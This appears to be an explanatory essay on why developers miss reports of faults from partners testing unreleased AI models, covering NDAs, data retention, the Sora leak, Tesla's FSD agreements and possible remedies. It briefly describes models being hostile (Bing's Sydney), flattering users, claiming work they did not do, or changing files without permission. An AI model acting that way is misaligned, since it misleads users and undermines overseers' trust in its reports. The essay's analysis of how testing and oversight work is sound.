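According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023), the customer service representative who answered one user's post didn't understand it and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. But in February, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team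 seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were genuine, though they resemble the ones Roose and others got. The tests in India also used earlier models, so fixing Sydney in November might not have prevented the trouble in February. But the complaints were on Microsoft's own website, and Parakhin's team had counted none. The reporting rate in the earlier formula should therefore count only reports that reach someone who can act on them.

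Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a fair argument for testing with real users, but Microsoft had already tested with them, and they had found the problem. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but they wouldn't have needed to if support staff had known where to send a report of a hostile chatbot.

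### What contracts let testers say

Gupta could post the replies on a public forum, but many partners can't. Companies rarely publish their contracts with individual partners, so the best evidence comes from standard terms and a few published excerpts. They vary widely:

- AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, treats everything a customer observes while testing a beta service as confidential, along with "the existence of" the beta. AWS owns any observations the customer sends it, and the customer may use its observations only for its own internal evaluation.
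- Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* tell customers not to "disclose Generated Output to a third party". But the rule exempts a long list of models on Google's main AI platform for businesses, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer alpha, preview and early-access products "as-is" for testing and evaluation. That clause doesn't mention confidentiality, though a customer's main agreement may.
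- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave feedback to the customer's "sole discretion". They cover anything that a customer "would reasonably understand to be confidential or proprietary", which presumably includes most of what a partner learns about an unreleased model.

AWS lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they include everything needed to repeat the test, but a benchmark of a beta would presumably still count as a confidential observation. Google's rule might let a tester describe a bad reply, but if the problem is flattery, a description is much less convincing than the reply itself.

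Outside assessors need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Contract excerpts from OpenAI define the output of unreleased models, including individual versions, as confidential. If an assessor finds a fault in an early version and OpenAI changes the model before release, the evidence could stay confidential after launch. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it names several assessors that have published after review, including METR and Apollo Research.

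Anthropic and OpenAI both let business customers disclose confidential information when the law requires it, but that exception doesn't clearly cover a tester who wants to warn a regulator voluntarily. The confidentiality terms directly limit what the public and other testers learn, though they don't stop a tester from telling the developer about a fault.

### What the developer can't see

A partner's duties to its clients can prevent it from sharing information with the developer. Suppose a lawyer sees a model invent a clause in a client's merger agreement. The developer would need the agreement and the model's reply to find out what went wrong, but the lawyer has to keep them secret. The lawyer may report only that the model sometimes makes things up.

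If the developer kept logs, it could search them for the conversation. But some business customers have zero data retention, so the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff can't review these customers' content. In a pilot on such terms, the developer would rely almost entirely on automated checks and whatever testers chose to report.

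Developers have recently looked for ways around this, mainly to catch misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company has a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Its *Service Specific Terms* state that the rule overrides any earlier promise of zero retention.

The Stack reported that some customers disliked Anthropic's data retention policy. Anthropic has since offered to let businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and it lets some of them use zero retention temporarily. OpenAI is testing a system that would send the company only a narrow safety signal about a customer's use, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

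Consumer chats are easier to examine. Anthropic already kept conversations from individual Claude accounts, so the 30-day rule changed nothing for those users. A developer may therefore learn more from searching the public's chats than from a pilot with a few dozen businesses that don't let it keep theirs. Even when the developer has business data, a monitor built to catch customers' hacking attempts won't necessarily detect that the model is flattering them.

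Preview terms also discourage some of the most sensitive work. AWS says that customers generally should not use betas "for processing sensitive data". Google Cloud's pre-release agreement limits most government customers to test or experimental data unless Google agrees otherwise, and bars patient records protected by US health privacy law without Google's consent. These precautions are sensible for unfinished products, but a hospital that tests a model on invented patient records doesn't give the developer evidence from real work, which was the main argument for using partners.

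### What testers don't know

Developers don't tell testers everything either. Google Cloud may change a test product without notice, so a tester who can't reproduce last week's fault may not know whether Google has fixed it. Theo Browne's claim that the released GPT-5 differed from the version he had tested raises the same problem. According to Matsakis, Microsoft didn't initially reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India or what feedback it had collected there. People who tried the new Bing in 2023 therefore weren't warned that it might be hostile.

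Telling testers little can help, because people who have read a list of known faults may look for those and miss others. bolt.new's staff held back their first impressions of Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar reason. But if partners can never discuss what they find with each other, each may dismiss a strange reply as a fluke.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs twice on average during a pilot with 20 partners, and that people ignore it the first time but report it if they see it again. If each partner knows only about its own conversations, the chance that any partner sees the fault at least twice is about 9%. If all 20 share what they see, the chance that the group sees it at least twice is about 59%. A developer could get this benefit by giving partners a private chat channel, without letting them speak publicly.

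### The artists who leaked Sora

In November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, protested by giving the public access to it. In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that "every output needs to be approved by the OpenAI team before sharing". They wrote that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay, while OpenAI would choose a few of them through a competition and screen their films. They had come to see the program as publicity more than a chance to experiment or criticize.

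OpenAI shut off access for all the artists after three hours. By the next morning, more than 630 people had signed the letter, Quartz reported. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). It also said that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritize features and safeguards. The reply partly addresses the complaint about unpaid work, but not the one about approval.

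OpenAI may have had good reasons to check what artists shared. An unfinished video generator could produce a convincing fake of a real person, and OpenAI had earlier asked DALL·E 2 testers not to share realistic faces. But a rule that covers every output also lets a company hold back clips that merely look bad. By then, the public had little to judge Sora by except OpenAI's own clips and occasional demonstrations.

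The letter is good evidence that testers resented the approval rule, but not that the rule kept OpenAI from hearing about problems. It doesn't identify a fault that OpenAI suppressed, or say that artists couldn't complain to the company privately.

### Tesla's self-driving testers

In October 2020, Tesla began letting selected customers and employees try software it calls Full Self-Driving on public roads. A year later, the news site Motherboard reported that testers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement that barred them from speaking to the media. In the agreement, as quoted by Electrek, Tesla also told testers to share "responsibly and selectively" on social media and to consider posting fewer videos, and reminded them that many people wanted the company to fail.

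On October 12, the US road-safety regulator ordered Tesla to hand over its agreements with testers and answer questions about them under oath by November 1, or face fines of up to $22,992 a day (NHTSA, 2021). The regulator relies on reports from drivers to find defects, and it called any agreement that might "prevent or dissuade" testers from sending it safety concerns "unacceptable". It added that even limits on what testers said publicly made safety information harder to get.

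Tesla had apparently dropped the NDA by then. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, seemed to confirm this on Twitter on October 11, the day before the order. Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla shouldn’t have an NDA for its Full Self-Driving* (2021) reported that he had already said Tesla shouldn't have one. The order therefore didn't cause the change, although the news coverage may have.

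It is less clear what Tesla told the regulator. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) says that Tesla asked to keep an entire response in the same investigation confidential, so there is no public version. But the notice doesn't mention the order about NDAs. *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (Mihalascu, 2021) reports that Tesla had also asked to keep its answers to a separate August request confidential.

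The agreement didn't silence everyone. Electrek noted that testers had posted videos of the software making potentially dangerous mistakes, and Tesla hadn't had them taken down. Those videos don't show how many other testers kept quiet, or whether they had seen different faults.

Tesla and the regulator had a similar argument in 2016, over agreements that customers signed in return for free or discounted repairs. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla said that it would never stop a customer from talking to the regulator and that the agreement didn't mention the agency. But a customer who has promised not to discuss an incident may not realize that the regulator is an exception. The same could be true of an engineer who has signed a general NDA for an AI pilot and has no lawyer to ask.

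### Whether NDAs change what testers report

None of these disputes shows that an NDA changed which problems a developer heard about. NHTSA wrote that Tesla's agreements might deter reports but gave no example of a report they had deterred. NDAs probably keep some faults from the public, because that is their purpose. There is less reason to think they keep faults from the developer, since testers are free to report privately.

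Developers also have good reasons to want confidentiality. An early version may have faults that the developer will fix within a week, and a viral screenshot of them could mislead people about the finished model. OpenAI argues that NDAs let it give assessors information it would otherwise withhold. For example, some assessors have seen selected results from OpenAI's own tests.

Confidentiality could even make testers more candid. A company may be more willing to describe an embarrassing failure in its own product if it knows the developer won't disclose it. Google Cloud treats testers' feedback and data as confidential information, which may protect the customer as much as it protects Google. This argument is a plausible inference.

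Private reports put less pressure on a developer than public ones. Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations within weeks of the launch, after embarrassing news coverage, although Gupta's post had been on its forum since November. OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts and withdrew it after the public complained. An NDA might not stop testers from reporting a fault to the developer, but it can remove the threat of publicity that makes the developer act.

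A developer could measure how NDAs affect reporting by allowing a randomly chosen half of its partners to publish whatever they found once the model was released. It could then compare the number and kind of faults that each half reported during the pilot. With only 20 partners, the result would be too uncertain to be useful, but with the nearly 200 who tried GPT-5.5, a large difference might show up.

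### What partners gain from staying on good terms

Apart from any contractual duty, a partner may keep quiet because it wants early access to the next model too. AWS and Google Cloud can end a tester's access at any time, and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or end customers' access to its optional programs for restricted models. Companies need such clauses for security and other ordinary reasons. But a startup that depends on having new features ready for launch day, or a blogger known for early reviews, may not want to be remembered as difficult.

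It is hard to tell how often developers stop inviting testers who complain, because they have no reason to announce it. Fear of losing access doesn't silence everyone. Several early testers of GPT-5 published its faults, and Matt Shumer said publicly that he preferred a rival's model to GPT-5.6. But they were well-known reviewers, who would have lost credibility by publishing reviews without criticism. An engineer at a small software company doesn't have that reason to complain in public.

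Publicity at launch is another incentive. Anthropic asks its commercial customers to "consider in good faith" any request for an executive's quote about why they use its products. People asked why they use a product will mostly list its advantages. The customer can refuse, but a quote in a launch announcement is free advertising for a small company. The company's engineers may also find it awkward to report that a model misleads people after their boss has praised it.

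A partner's investment in its own product can both encourage and discourage reporting. If it has spent weeks rebuilding an app around the new model, it needs the developer to fix any fault that would drive customers away, so it has good reason to report such faults privately. It also has a reason not to discuss them publicly, because a fault in the model is now a fault in its app. It has little reason to report a fault that its customers enjoy. For example, a company that sells a companion chatbot might see that a more flattering model leads to longer conversations and conclude that the model is better.

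The most common obstacle is probably that reporting takes time and is unpaid. Google Cloud tells testers not to expect compensation. An engineer with a deadline will report an error that stops the work, because that is the quickest way to get it fixed. If the model is merely condescending, or changes a file nobody needed, the engineer can correct it and move on. Writing up the incident would take longer and mostly help other people.

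### Ways to lose fewer reports

The easiest improvement is to ask partners directly about the model's behavior. A developer could send each tester a short weekly form asking, for example, whether the model claimed to have done something it hadn't or changed anything without permission. The form should accept answers in any language and go to the team that works on behavior, with a copy to the account representative. Filling it in takes less effort than writing a report from scratch, and a tester who doesn't think of flattery as a bug might still tick a box for it.

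The developer should also test whether reports get through. It could have a few trusted partners send 50 made-up complaints through support forums, account representatives and any other route that testers use. If only 20 reached the right team, it would know that 60% were getting lost. To estimate how many faults testers never report, which this test wouldn't show, the developer could check a random sample of conversations from partners who agreed to share them. Anthropic already has a voluntary program in which customers let it use their data, including for training.

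For partners that don't share conversations, a developer might adapt the new systems for detecting misuse. It could run a grader for flattery or false claims inside the partner's cloud storage and collect only the counts. The developer could then tell that something was wrong without seeing a client's documents, but it would still need an example to understand the cause. A partner might also object to software that could be used to monitor its staff.

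Contracts should say plainly that testers may report safety problems to a regulator, whether or not the law requires it. The Tesla dispute suggests that leaving this unstated isn't enough. Developers could also let testers publish serious faults after a fixed period, such as 90 days, even if the faulty version never reached the public. That would keep unfinished work confidential long enough for developers to fix it, and would give them a deadline.

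Legal protection would help some testers more than others. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. An independent researcher who provokes a model into breaking its rules needs that promise, but it does little for a partner worried about losing its place in the next pilot, because it doesn't oblige the developer to invite the partner back.

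Paying people for reports could make up for the time they take to write. Anthropic's safety bug bounty pays people who find ways around its models' safeguards, but it isn't meant for problems like a model overpraising a business plan. A bounty for behavioral problems would need clear rules about what counts, or it would attract too many trivial complaints. It could start with faults that are easy to verify, such as a model claiming that a user approved something when they hadn't.

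Outside auditors could check whether a developer acts on the problems testers report. The White House said in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. The deadline follows from a voluntary accord signed that September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Those standards could require a developer to record every behavioral problem that testers report and what it did about each one.

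An auditor could then pick reports at random and follow them from the tester to whoever decided what to do. It could also compare the complaints with the system card to see which ones the developer left out. But an auditor that wants the developer to hire it again has the same incentive as a partner that wants another invitation. OpenAI says it never ties assessors' pay to their results, which removes the most obvious pressure but not the hope of future work. Having someone other than the developer choose the auditor would reduce that incentive more.
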